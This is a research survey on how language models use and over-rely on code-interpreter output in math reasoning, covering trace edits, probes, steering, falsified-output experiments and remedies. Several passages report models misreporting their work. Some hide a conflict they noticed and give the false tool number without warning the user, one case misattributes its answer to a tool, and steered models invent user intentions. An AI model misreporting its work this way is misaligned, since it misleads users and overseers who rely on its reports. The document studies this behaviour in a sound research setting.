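The table shows how to interpret a change to one part of a trace, assuming that the other parts stay as they were.

| What changes | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prose only | The answer depended on the prose, or the conflict with the output made the model start again | The prose was decorative, the model repaired the error, or the edit missed the part that mattered |
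| Code only, keeping the old output | The model reread the code and no longer trusted the output | The model took the output without rereading the code, or had another reason to believe the answer |
| Output only | The answer depended on the output, which may be sound use | The model had another source for the answer, or noticed the false output |
| Tool removed | The tool helped, or the second run happened to go differently | The model can manage without the tool, but may still have relied on it when it was there |

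The nugget problem shows why an unchanged answer is hard to interpret. Suppose an experimenter changes the pack of 20 to a pack of 19 in the model's opening prose but leaves the original code and output in place. The largest impossible total for packs of 6, 9 and 19 is 41, so a model that follows the edit should answer 41. But the context still contains a loop over packs of 20 that returned 43, so the model will probably answer 43, even if its original prose determined what code it wrote.

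To test for that, the experimenter has to delete everything after the edit and let the model write new code. *Project Ariadne* (2026) formally describes this procedure for agents in general, which is to replace one step and rerun the agent from that point. If the new answer is 41, the prose shaped the code. If it is 43, the model may have taken the pack sizes straight from the question, or it may have corrected the 19.

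Reading the new text will reveal the correction if the model mentions it, but not if the model silently writes 20 in the code. Forcing an answer straight after the edit prevents a correction, but also removes reasoning the model would normally do. Repeated runs help separate the effect of the edit from ordinary variation. So does a harmless edit, such as a change of wording, which Pan and Pan included as a placebo in their arithmetic tasks.

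No study found so far edits the prose, code and output separately in mathematical interpreter traces, though one may exist. The closest test of prose alone uses a file-system agent. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked small Qwen models to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. They built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then gave the model one history with the reasoning it had written for the other.

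In 114 pairs of scenarios that differed in whether a file was locked, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it had its own reasoning. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43 pairs, although the history still showed that the file was locked. Changing only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked changed what the model did in only one pair. Mouseli and Moayedi infer that the model follows the conclusions and plan of the whole text. An experimenter who had edited only the sentences about the lock could have wrongly concluded that the reasoning had no effect on what the model did.

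The code can be tested in a similar way. Suppose the experimenter lowers the loop's limit from 1,000 to 40 but keeps the output of 43. The edited loop would print 37, so a model that checks the output against the code should point out the mismatch. If it answers 43 without comment, it may have copied the output without checking it, or it may have been able to produce the answer without the output. Rerunning the edited code would instead test how the model responds to an output that is wrong but matches the code.

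The best-studied edit changes only the tool's output. In *CodeV* (2025), a study of a model that writes code to examine images, replacing or removing the returned images changed only about 8 to 10 percent of the model's answers. The model often used another method, such as reasoning from text alone. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) removes the tool to test whether agents that work with images can solve anything with tools that they couldn't already solve without them. This measures what the tool adds to the model's abilities, which can be zero even if the model used the tool's output in a particular run.

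Editing one part at a time can also miss a dependence. Suppose the model derives 43 in prose and then gets 43 from a program. If the experimenter corrupts only the derivation or only the program's output, the other still supports 43, so the answer might change only when both are wrong. A full experiment would therefore include edits to the parts in combination.

A simpler check compares the final answer with the log. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* reports that, in real mathematical traces, the answer appeared in some code output in 99.2 percent of THINC's runs, 88.4 percent of ReTool's and 74.3 percent of rStar2's. A match doesn't show that the answer depended on the output, because a call that only confirms a finished derivation would also count as a match. An answer can also depend on the output without appearing in it. If a program prints 17/32 and the question asks for the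 sum of numerator and denominator, the answer is 49, which may never appear in the output.

### Whether readers can see which steps matter

All of these edits require a choice of what to change. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, instead measure a step's importance without altering the text. They stop the model just before the step, let it finish many times and count how often it reaches its original answer. They do the same just after the step. The difference is the step's "advantage":

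```
advantage = P(original answer | text including the step)
          − P(original answer | text before the step)
```

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The two remarks look equally important in the text, but the first, about the problem's setup, had no effect on the probability of a correct answer. The second, about the coordinates of point A, led the model to find a sign error, which raised the probability from about 52 to 94 percent.

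Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the probability by more than 10 percentage points, after allowing for sampling error. Only 1.8 percent of steps by Qwen3-1.7B met this standard in their main test. Language models asked to identify these steps from the text did poorly, so the team also tested models trained for the task. Of the 0.5 percent of steps that the trained models ranked highest, 55 to 60 percent were consequential in solutions with wrong answers, but only 8 to 16 percent in solutions with correct answers. Sampling noise does not fully explain the low figure for correct solutions, because the highest score it allows there is about 72 percent.

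A person reading a correct solution may also struggle to tell where the model worked out the answer, because the wording of a step seems to be weak evidence of what caused the answer. The same applies to judges and process reward models that score a solution step by step. They can still assess whether each step is valid, and can mark a missing upper bound as a gap however the model found its answer.

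A step can also be necessary even if its advantage is low. Du and colleagues describe a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any starting point. Each step is needed for the derivation, but none changes the probability of the answer. Similarly, if a model runs the nugget search in every continuation and always gets 43, the interpreter call has zero advantage, even though every answer comes from the search.

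This affects another of the study's conclusions. Turning on thinking mode raised the share of Qwen3-1.7B's solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step onward from 24 to 61 percent. Du and colleagues write that such problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But each repeated attempt includes a full chain of reasoning, so a high success rate shows that the model solves the problem reliably and doesn't show that it had the answer before it started writing.

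### Probes and steering

A more direct way to look for early decisions is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the model's activations. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether a model would call a tool. For a vector of activations x, the probe calculates

```
P(tool call) = σ(w · x)
```

Training sets the weights w, and the function σ converts the weighted sum into a probability. The team trained separate probes for different layers and points in the text, including the point just before the first reasoning token.

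AUROC measures a probe's accuracy as the chance that it gives a higher score to a random case with a tool call than to a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Before any reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of two models and two benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three. Accuracy fell early in the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end.

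A probe can predict what a model will do without detecting a decision, because the activations also contain information about the prompt. If the user asks for a song and the only available tool sets the volume, a tool call is unlikely from the prompt alone. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the words of the prompt helps check for this. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file-system task, such a classifier recovered which files were locked about as well as probes did, with 77 percent balanced accuracy against 79 percent for Qwen3-8B. A model also may not use the information a probe can recover. Ye and colleagues' probes recovered the nesting depth of brackets from Gemma's activations with 82 percent accuracy on a task where its written answers were never right.

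Steering tests whether the information has an effect. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average activations before tool calls, subtracted the average before other responses, and added a multiple of the difference v to the model's activations h:

```
h′ = h + αv
```

A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call, and a negative α pushes it away from one. The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting with reasoning on, out of 100 test cases in each direction.

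| Model and benchmark | Call removed | Call added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

The paper's abstract gives the overall range as 7 to 79 percent. A vector taken from an unrelated decision flipped none, so disturbing the model doesn't alone explain the effect.

The model often defended the new decision in its written reasoning. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark". Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can only change the volume, but with steering it argues that the volume function must be what the user needs and sets the volume to 100. On When2Call, steering added a call to 62 of Qwen3-4B's responses, and two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of them. They judged that the model invented facts or user intentions in 53 of these responses, and that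 in the other five it acknowledged a constraint and then dismissed it.

This shows that fluent reasoning can accompany a decision that an experimenter imposed. It is weaker evidence that models normally decide first and reason afterwards. The team calculated the vector from activations taken before the reasoning began, but applied it while the model read the prompt and throughout its response. The steering could therefore have changed the reasoning, which could then have led to the call.

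The experiments also examined whether open models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters decide to call a general-purpose function, which is a different choice from the one at issue in mathematics. A model that decides immediately to run Python may still use the output soundly. To study over-reliance, a probe would have to track what the model concludes from the output, for example whether it had settled on 43 before the loop ran.

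Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, traced the decision to call a tool. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, where the first token of the response shows whether the model is making a call. They built pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, with "write" leading to a tool call and "discuss" to a text reply. They then averaged the difference in activations between the paired requests, at one layer just before the response, to get a "tool-call vector".

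On the held-out pairs, adding the vector to "discuss" requests always produced a call, and subtracting it from "write" requests always prevented one. These were favourable cases because the team had selected pairs in which the verb already made this difference. In long customer-service conversations with many tools, adding the vector produced calls in 70.0 percent of turns where the model had replied with text, and subtracting it suppressed 36.7 percent of calls. Random vectors of the same size changed at most 1.5 percent.

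Gong and colleagues also found that whether a tool was called depended largely on the text surrounding the request. With the usual instructions and tool descriptions, the average probability of a call was 0.85 for neutral coding requests. Removing the template that shows how to format a call almost eliminated calls. When only the template was present, calls were nearly certain, even for requests to discuss the code. If the same holds for mathematics, a model's decision to run Python may reflect the developer's prompt more than the need for computation.

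## What models do when their reasoning and the code output disagree

A model that runs Python can still ignore the result. Its written reasoning and the code output usually point to the same answer, so a reader can tell which one the model followed only when they disagree, by looking at the final answer. Researchers have created such disagreements by falsifying the output, and have also looked for them in ordinary transcripts. The first method has led to criticism that models accept false output too readily, and the second to criticism that they ignore correct output.

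### An interpreter that returns false numbers

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a web search, a second model that summarises documents, or a code executor, and falsified what the tool returned. For the code executor they used 300 arithmetic problems, 50 each on addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. The model wrote its own Python, which ran normally. Software then replaced every number o in the printed output with a false number o′:

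```
o′ = s × o × r   or   o′ = s × o ÷ r,   where r = 1 + p/100
```

The value of p sets the size of the error, from 1 to 100 in the main condition and from 101 to 10,000 in a harsher one. The sign s is +1 for half the problems and −1 for the rest. If the program crashed, the model received the real error message.

One problem asks for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is about 7.0468. If p is 25, then r is 1.25, and the model receives 8.8085 if the software multiplies by r or 5.6374 if it divides, possibly with a minus sign. A model could reject all of these without running code, because 2.5⁷ is about 610 and 2.5⁸ is about 1,526, so the logarithm must be a little over 7.

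The factor stays the same throughout a problem, so if the model recomputes the logarithm with a different formula, it gets 8.8085 again, which looks like confirmation. Printing the number 1 would reveal the error, because the output would be 1.25.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the final answer matches a falsified number. Adoption alone doesn't show over-reliance, because people give models tools partly for work the models can't do themselves. Yang and colleagues therefore added the override rate, which is the adoption rate on problems that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

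When the code output was off by 1 to 100 percent, models adopted the false number in 35.5 percent of cases on average and overrode it in 33.5 percent. The table gives percentages for eight of the models. The last two columns split the adoption rate by whether the false number kept the correct sign.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Adoption | Override | Adoption, sign kept | Adoption, sign reversed |
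|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 93.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91.1 | 19.2 | 17.0 | 36.2 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 83.4 | 20.4 | 14.9 | 40.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 87.6 | 39.4 | 37.0 | 65.1 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.3 | 48.4 | 42.8 | 73.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 75.1 | 22.4 |
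| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6 | 60.4 | 60.2 | 77.1 | 43.8 |
| Mean of all 14 | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 | 56.3 | 14.7 |

The average adoption rate depends heavily on the team's choice to reverse the sign of half the false numbers. When the sign was right, models adopted more than half of the false numbers. Mean adoption fell only to 24.5 percent for errors of 101 to 10,000 percent, and GPT-OSS-120B still adopted 52.3 percent of these.

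Models rejected false output more often when the arithmetic was easy to check. They adopted the false value in 13.0 percent of runs on addition, 42.7 percent on multiplication and 57.1 percent on logarithms. GPT-OSS-120B adopted the false value in every logarithm run, even when that value was negative and all the correct answers were positive. On powers it adopted 50.0 percent of the false values, the rate it would have if it rejected every negative value and accepted all the others.

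Word problems gave lower rates. On 871 problems from GSM-Hard, the large-number set from *PAL*, seven models had a mean adoption rate of 21.5 percent and a mean override rate of 21.4 percent. The software never reversed the sign in these problems, so the fairer comparison is with the 56.3 percent for arithmetic with the sign kept, though that figure covers all 14 models. The story in a word problem may help a model notice an error because it suggests the rough size of the answer and makes some results implausible, such as a fractional number of people. Rates ranged from 1.7 percent for Gemma-4-12B to 36.4 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

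The code experiment didn't include the strongest models of 2026. Yang and colleagues tested four larger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, only on web search, where each adopted roughly half of the false results. Those results are weak evidence about how the models would handle arithmetic, because a model can multiply numbers itself but can't work out who currently holds an office.

### The same number from a user

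Six of the models also received the falsified numbers in a message from the user instead of from the code interpreter. Adoption fell from 40.2 to 1.8 percent, and the override rate fell from 39.4 to 0.2 percent. The same change made little difference for web search, where adoption was 75.4 percent when the result came from the tool and 77.4 percent when it came from the user.

The models seem to have benefited from the user's number when it was correct. Their accuracy was then about 97 percent, only about 3 points lower than with correct tool output, while the same six models averaged about 86 percent working alone. They also rejected nearly all the user's false numbers, so they can't have accepted false tool output only because they were unable to recognise it as false.

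The tool condition also differs from the user condition in that the model has written the program itself and can see that it is right, which makes the output look more credible. The instructions may differ too. The system prompt includes "Use the tool to solve the problem" for models with the code executor, and "Solve the problem yourself" for models without a tool. In the web-search test, the user condition used the no-tool prompt. If the code test did the same, some of the gap reflects models following instructions.

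### What the reasoning mentions and the answer leaves out

Models often noted the conflict in their reasoning before they gave the false answer. Yang and colleagues had a judge model read the last part of the reasoning in runs where the model adopted a false number that was off by 1 to 100 percent. For two Qwen models, the judge had the full text.

| Model | Mentions a conflict | Mentions the correct value | Warns the user |
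|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 87.9% (312 of 355) | 73.0% (259 of 355) | 0.0% (0 of 355) |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.0% (166 of 173) | 64.2% (111 of 173) | 6.9% (12 of 173) |

In most of these runs, the correct answer appeared in the model's own text, but the model still reported the other number. The model may not have settled on the correct value, because the judge counted any mention of it, even one the model later dismissed as its own mistake. The judge also counted remarks about rounding or formatting as conflicts. Human annotators checked the judge's conflict labels only on web-search traces, where they disagreed with about 16 percent of the conflicts it reported. If the error rate on the code traces were similar, a large majority of the runs would still contain a real conflict.

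For the GPT models, the judge saw only summaries of the reasoning. The summaries mentioned a conflict in 13.8 percent of GPT-5.4-nano's adopting runs and 4.1 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's, and they mentioned the correct value in less than 1 percent. The GPT models may have noticed fewer conflicts than the Qwen models, or they may have noticed conflicts that the summaries left out. The two Gemini models had readable summaries for only 8 of 289 adopting runs, too few to draw conclusions about them.

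In the Qwen runs, the chain of thought is fairly faithful, since it records the disagreement that preceded the answer, but the answer itself leaves the disagreement out. Across all 14 models and both sizes of error, only 119 of the 7,520 answers that adopted the code output (1.6 percent) warned the user about it, and 74 of those came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Someone monitoring the full chain could have caught many of the errors that someone reading only the answers would almost always have missed.

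A wrong number comes without an error message, the most obvious sign of trouble. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into the tools of six models that handled tasks such as travel booking and file management. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8 percent of trials with a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials where the call succeeded, so some of the 58.8 percent may be false alarms. Kraishan judged detection from what the model wrote after the call, so a model that noticed a wrong value but didn't mention it counted as not noticing.

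A model can also reject the false output and still misreport what happened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a mathematics problem where the tool returned 492 and the correct answer was 491. The model answered 491 and claimed that the tool had returned it, so a reader would have believed that the computation supported the answer.

Anthropic traced how this happened with an attribution graph, a map of which internal features contributed to an output. One mechanism carried "ends in 92" from the tool result. A competing one carried "ends in 91" from a calculation the model had done while reading the question, before it called the tool, and this second mechanism determined the answer. Anthropic concludes that the substitution itself wasn't intentional deception. After the model had written 491, however, features associated with deception became active, which Anthropic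 takes as a sign that the model then recognised its report as misleading. The graph covers only one episode, but it shows a concrete case of a model that had its answer before the code ran.

### Probes and steering after a false output

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of the conflict in the activations of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B. They trained probes to tell whether the number in the first code output was correct, using activations from just after that output, before the model resumed writing. They used only runs in which the model went on to accept the number. The AUROC was 0.997 for Qwen, 0.993 for GPT-OSS and 1.000 for Gemma.

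Such scores show that the activations differed, but not that the models recognised the numbers as false. Multiplying a number by an arbitrary factor can add decimal places as well as change its value. A sum of two numbers with three decimals normally has at most three decimals itself, but 512.345 × 1.37 is 701.91265. A probe might detect the extra digits. Training a classifier on the printed text alone would show how much of the score such cues can explain.

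Steering gives some evidence that the difference affects behaviour. The team averaged the difference in activations between false and correct output on 200 problems, then added a multiple α of it while the model worked on another 100. A positive α makes the activations more like those that follow false output, and α = 1 adds the full average difference. These are the results for Qwen3-30B, in percent:

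| α | False output adopted | Correct despite false output | Correct with true output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 86 | 3 | not tested |
| 0 | 58 | 23 | 100 |
| +0.25 | 45 | 29 | 100 |
| +0.5 | 40 | 18 | 99 |
| +1 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

The six additional correct answers out of 100 at α = +0.25 could be due to chance. The rise in adoption from 58 to 86 percent at α = −0.25 is much harder to attribute to chance, so the direction probably influences whether Qwen accepts an output. Steering at full strength mostly broke the model, which got only 10 percent right even when the output was true.

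The other two models responded differently. Steering Gemma at +0.25 barely changed how often it adopted false numbers (from 28 to 25 percent), but its accuracy with false output fell from 17 to 7 percent. Steering it in the opposite direction, at −0.5, raised accuracy to 36 percent and left adoption at 29 percent. At α = +1, GPT-OSS-20B adopted fewer false numbers (31 percent instead of 46), but the share of runs without a gradable answer rose from 23 to 41 percent. A model that only becomes less likely to accept a false value may still give another wrong number or no answer.

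### Whether trusting the tool was a mistake

Yang and colleagues call these results overreliance, but the label doesn't obviously fit by the standard of a mathematical argument. A computation alone can establish the value of a logarithm, so no derivation is missing. The models had also been instructed to use the tool, and nothing in the prompt suggested that it was faulty. Accepting the tool's output was a mistake only if the models had good enough reason to doubt it.

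Suppose that an interpreter prints a wrong number once in 10,000 runs and that the model's own arithmetic is right 93 percent of the time, which is about GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy without the tool. If they disagree and one of them is right, there are two possibilities:

```
tool right, model wrong:  0.9999 × 0.07 = 0.069993
tool wrong, model right:  0.0001 × 0.93 = 0.000093

odds in favour of the tool = 0.069993 / 0.000093 ≈ 750
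```

When the model's reasoning and the interpreter's output disagree, the odds are about 750 to 1 that the interpreter is right. This estimate assumes that the model and the interpreter make mistakes independently, that the model is equally reliable on every problem, and that the program computes what the problem asks for. The interpreter's error rate of one in 10,000 is invented, and a real interpreter probably gets ordinary arithmetic wrong far less often.

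More generally, let e be the chance that the output is wrong and m the chance that the model's own answer is right. The odds in favour of the tool are (1 − e)(1 − m) / (e × m), and they change a great deal with the situation:

| Situation | e | m | Odds in favour of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic, reliable interpreter | 0.01% | 93% | 750 to 1 |
| The same, with an occasional slip in the code | 0.2% | 93% | 38 to 1 |
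| A longer program that may contain a bug | 5% | 93% | 1.4 to 1 |
| A fact that the model can be nearly certain of | 0.01% | 99.999% | 1 to 10 |

In practice, wrong output usually comes from a wrong program. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) notes that most errors from code interpreters and other deterministic tools originate in the input. On a competition problem, e therefore has to include the chance that the code tests the wrong condition or stops too early, which gives a model much less reason to defer to the output. Yang and colleagues' experiment reversed this situation, since the program was normally right and its output wrong. A model that reread its code, ordinarily a sensible check, would have found no error.

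The override rate also doesn't show whether deference was reasonable, because it is based on information that the model lacks. The researchers know that the model solves a given problem in at least two of three attempts, but during a run the model has only one calculation of its own and an output that contradicts it. Models did take some account of their own ability. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that they adopted nearly half of the false numbers on problems they couldn't reliably solve alone, compared with a third on those they could.

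Models can also become more sceptical of a tool when they are told it may be wrong. Sun and colleagues gave models a broken calculator and found that they often copied its answer and invented a justification. GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step, answered 46 percent of the problems correctly. Adding a warning that the tool could be wrong, with an instruction to verify its output, raised this to 81 percent.

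Deferring to a tool can be defensible even when the tool is often wrong. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) told small Qwen models to consult a trained predictor when sorting research papers by subject. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers matched the predictor's in 97.6 to 99.2 percent of cases, depending on the group of papers, although the predictor was right in only 30 to 71 percent. Working from the text alone, the same model was right in 16 to 42 percent of cases, and it did worse than the predictor in every group. If the model had to rely on one source for all the papers, the predictor was the better choice. The model is easier to fault for not seeking more evidence. The tool could also return a score designed to flag doubtful predictions, but in 83 percent of queries the model made a single call, read the label and stopped.

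At odds of 750 to 1 that the error is its own, a model that calculates the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5 as 7.047 by hand and reads 8.809 from the tool can reasonably conclude that it has probably made a mistake. It can't reasonably accept a negative result, because a number greater than 1 always has a positive logarithm to a base greater than 1. The odds also no longer apply once the model has found several impossible outputs in the same run, since each one makes a faulty tool more likely.

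A model that notices a conflict should report it even if it doesn't know which number is right. For example, it could write "Python returns 8.809, but my own estimate is just above 7", which is true whichever source is wrong and which a user could act on. The Qwen models had the information to write such a sentence in most of the runs where they adopted the code's output, but they almost never did.

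### Correct output that models ignored

Xu and colleagues found the opposite error in open-weight models trained to solve mathematics problems with Python. They used a language model to check more than 32,000 solutions for contradictions between the written reasoning and the code output. Between 40 and 60 percent of the solutions with wrong answers contained a contradiction, and in more than half of the conflicts the model kept to its own reasoning. They use the term "Tool Ignored" for cases where the output was correct but the model gave a different, wrong answer. These cases made up at least 15 percent of errors for each of the four models on each of the four problem sets.

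Their example is the trace in which the code returned 17 and the model answered 18. The problem asks for a², where a is the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Writing u for x², the squared distance from the origin to a point on the curve is

```
x² + y² = u + (u/2 − 9)²
        = u²/4 − 8u + 81
        = (u − 16)²/4 + 17
```

The square can't be negative, so the smallest value is 17, at u = 16, where x is 4 or −4 and y is −1. The model may have got 18 by measuring to a point where the curve crosses the x-axis, since y = 0 gives x² = 18, or it may have made a different mistake. Completing the square takes three lines, so the model could have settled the conflict by deriving the answer, without deciding which source to trust.

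Distrust of code output can waste effort even when the final answer is right. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* that DeepSeek-R1 often rechecked Python's results by hand, which they called "code result distrust". They inserted reminders such as "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations" into their training examples, but kept the model's checks of the code's logic. This fits the odds above, since Python's arithmetic is almost always right and a program's logic often isn't. A model trained this way would probably do worse in an experiment that falsifies the arithmetic, but that would be a poor reason to avoid the training.

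### How both findings can hold

Yang and colleagues report a percentage of all runs with false output, while Xu and colleagues report a percentage of wrong answers. VerlTool-7B, one of the models Xu and colleagues studied, averaged 54.2 percent accuracy over five problem sets. If 15 percent of its errors were cases of ignored output, those cases would be about 7 percent of all its answers.

Looking only at wrong answers also makes models seem more stubborn than they are. Suppose that a model meets 100 conflicts, that the tool is right in 90 of them and the model in the other 10, and that the model follows the tool nine times out of ten in both groups:

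| | Follows the tool | Keeps its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right (90) | 81 correct answers | 9 wrong answers |
| Model right (10) | 9 wrong answers | 1 correct answer |

A model might follow the tool in 90 of 100 conflicts and give 18 wrong answers, 9 because it adopted false output and 9 because it rejected correct output. An audit of those errors would suggest that the model favours neither source, while an experiment with false output would find that it adopts 90 percent of false numbers. Both descriptions would be accurate.

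The studies also used different models and tasks. Xu and colleagues tested specialised models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters on competition problems, where a program may be only one part of a long argument. Yang and colleagues mostly tested general-purpose models on problems that a single line of code can solve. On the competition problems, a model has often stated an answer in prose before it reads the output, and there is some reason to doubt the program. On the one-line problems, the only check on the output may be arithmetic the model does without code.

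The studies' prompts also encouraged opposite behavior. Yang and colleagues instructed models to use the tool. Xu and colleagues tested two SimpleTIR models, whose prompt describes the code result as auxiliary and includes the words "you can choose to believe or not believe it". Some of the difference between the studies may come from these instructions. However, the prompts for the other models in Xu and colleagues' audit don't contain this sentence, and models often ignored the code output in every setting.

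Both teams also tested remedies, including prompts and further training in one case and a confidence threshold for trusting code in the other. A remedy that only makes a model more sceptical of code output should make it accept fewer false numbers but ignore more correct ones. To reduce both errors, the model has to get better at judging whether its reasoning or the code output is right on each problem.

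## Prompts, training and checks meant to correct over-reliance

A remedy for over-reliance can change how a solution is worded, how much the answer depends on the tool, or how often the answer is right. Improving one of these doesn't necessarily improve the others. A model might learn to write "it follows that" instead of "the computation shows" while the same program still supplies the answer. It might also learn to recheck suspicious numbers without adding any argument to its solution.

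### Prompts

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues added an instruction after each problem for GPT-4.1 to treat code and its output "only as helpful hints, and derive the solution through mathematical reasoning". They tested this on the 1,000 PyMath problems they had used to compare models with and without the interpreter. The table gives the results in percent and includes a version of the model that they trained for the same purpose. In the last column, 50 means no preference.

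| Version of GPT-4.1 | Correct answers | Reference steps missed | Process score | Wins against the ordinary tool version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter | 24.6 | 48.1 | 88.6 | 54.4 |
| Interpreter (ordinary tool version) | 27.0 | 49.9 | 85.9 | – |
| Interpreter and instruction | 25.1 | 49.4 | 82.9 | 52.7 |
| Interpreter and training | 27.6 | 46.6 | 83.3 | 58.2 |

The paper reports that the instruction raised the win rate from 45.6 to 52.7 percent, but these figures come from different comparisons. The ordinary tool version won 45.6 percent of comparisons with GPT-4.1 without an interpreter. The instructed version won 52.7 percent of comparisons with the ordinary tool version. If the instruction had no effect, that second figure would be 50 percent, so the improvement is 2.7 points, not 7.1. The instructed model gave only 251 correct answers, and with so few solutions to compare,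 chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

The other measures don't show better arguments either. The miss rate fell by half a point and the process score fell by 3 points. The model also solved 19 fewer problems, which left it close to its accuracy without an interpreter. It may have run less code or used the output less, and in either case it could have lost answers that the tool had been supplying.

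Yang and colleagues wrote prompts to correct a different fault, adopting false output. They gave six models arithmetic problems, an interpreter whose printed numbers they had falsified, and one of three instructions. "Compare" tells the model to compare the output with what it knows and can derive. "Verify" tells it to respond to a conflict by doing one different check, rather than simply rerunning the code. "Disclose" tells it to state the competing values and the basis for each in its answer. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the final answer was a false number from the tool.

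| Model | No added instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 52.2 | 42.7 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 20.4 | 21.0 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.8 | 23.7 | 41.3 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 60.4 | 53.3 | 31.3 | 60.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.6 | 40.7 | 40.3 | 58.0 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 4.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Mean | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

Compare and Verify each lowered the mean rate by 9 or 10 points, and every model's accuracy stayed above 99 percent when the interpreter's output was correct. The effects varied widely between models. Compare halved GPT-5.4-mini's rate but lowered GPT-5.4-nano's much less, while Verify had a larger effect on GPT-5.4-nano. Gemma-4-31B and Muse Glimmer-30B, which had the lowest initial rates, barely changed.

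Verify calls for a different kind of check because rerunning the code would return the same false number. In the earlier example, where the interpreter gave 8.8085 for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, a model could raise 2.5 to the power 8.8085. The result should be 637.1, but the interpreter would return about 4,000, exposing the fault. Verify seems to have helped most where checking is easier. Adoption fell from 21.6 to 8.0 percent on additions, but only from 66.6 to 58.7 percent on logarithms.

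The Disclose instruction reduced adoption only slightly on average, and the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But adoption is a poor measure of this instruction, because a model that gives the false number and warns the user about the conflict has followed the instruction but still counts as having adopted the number.

Scepticism can also lower accuracy when the tool is right. With correct web-search results, the Compare instruction lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 90.7 to 71.5 percent. The arithmetic problems were unlikely to reveal such a drop, because a model that rechecks a correct sum will usually confirm it. A model's own reasoning is less dependable on competition problems, so the same instruction might lead it to discard correct output more often.

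### Preference training for GPT-4.1

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The training data are pairs of solutions to the same problem, one "chosen" and one "rejected". Training makes the chosen solution more likely relative to the rejected one, while a comparison with the original model discourages large changes. For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

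```
margin = β·log[p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)] − β·log[p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)]
loss   = −log σ(margin)
```

Here p is the probability the model being trained assigns to a solution, p₀ is the original model's probability, and σ converts the margin into a number between 0 and 1. At the start p equals p₀, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The team set β to 0.5. If the chosen solution becomes twice as likely and the rejected one stays the same, the margin rises to 0.35 and the loss falls to 0.53.

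GPT-4.1 itself wrote the chosen solutions when given the "helpful hints" instruction. To make the rejected solutions, the team had the same model rewrite a passage of prose that followed a code block so that the passage relied on the code's output and skipped steps. In the prompt, the team suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests" and told the model not to change the code or its output. Both solutions in a pair had to reach the correct answer, so answer correctness couldn't explain the preference.

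For the nugget problem, both solutions in such a pair would contain the same loop up to 1,000 and the same output, 43. The chosen solution would then show that 44 to 49 are possible and that adding packs of 6 to these gives every larger total, while the rejected one would say that the computation shows that 43 is the largest impossible total.

The two solutions are identical up to the rewritten passage, so the shared text cancels out of the margin. The model therefore gets no direct signal about which program to write in that text or whether to run one. It learns what to write after reading the output. It can reduce the loss by supplying the missing derivation, but also by avoiding phrases common in rejected solutions.

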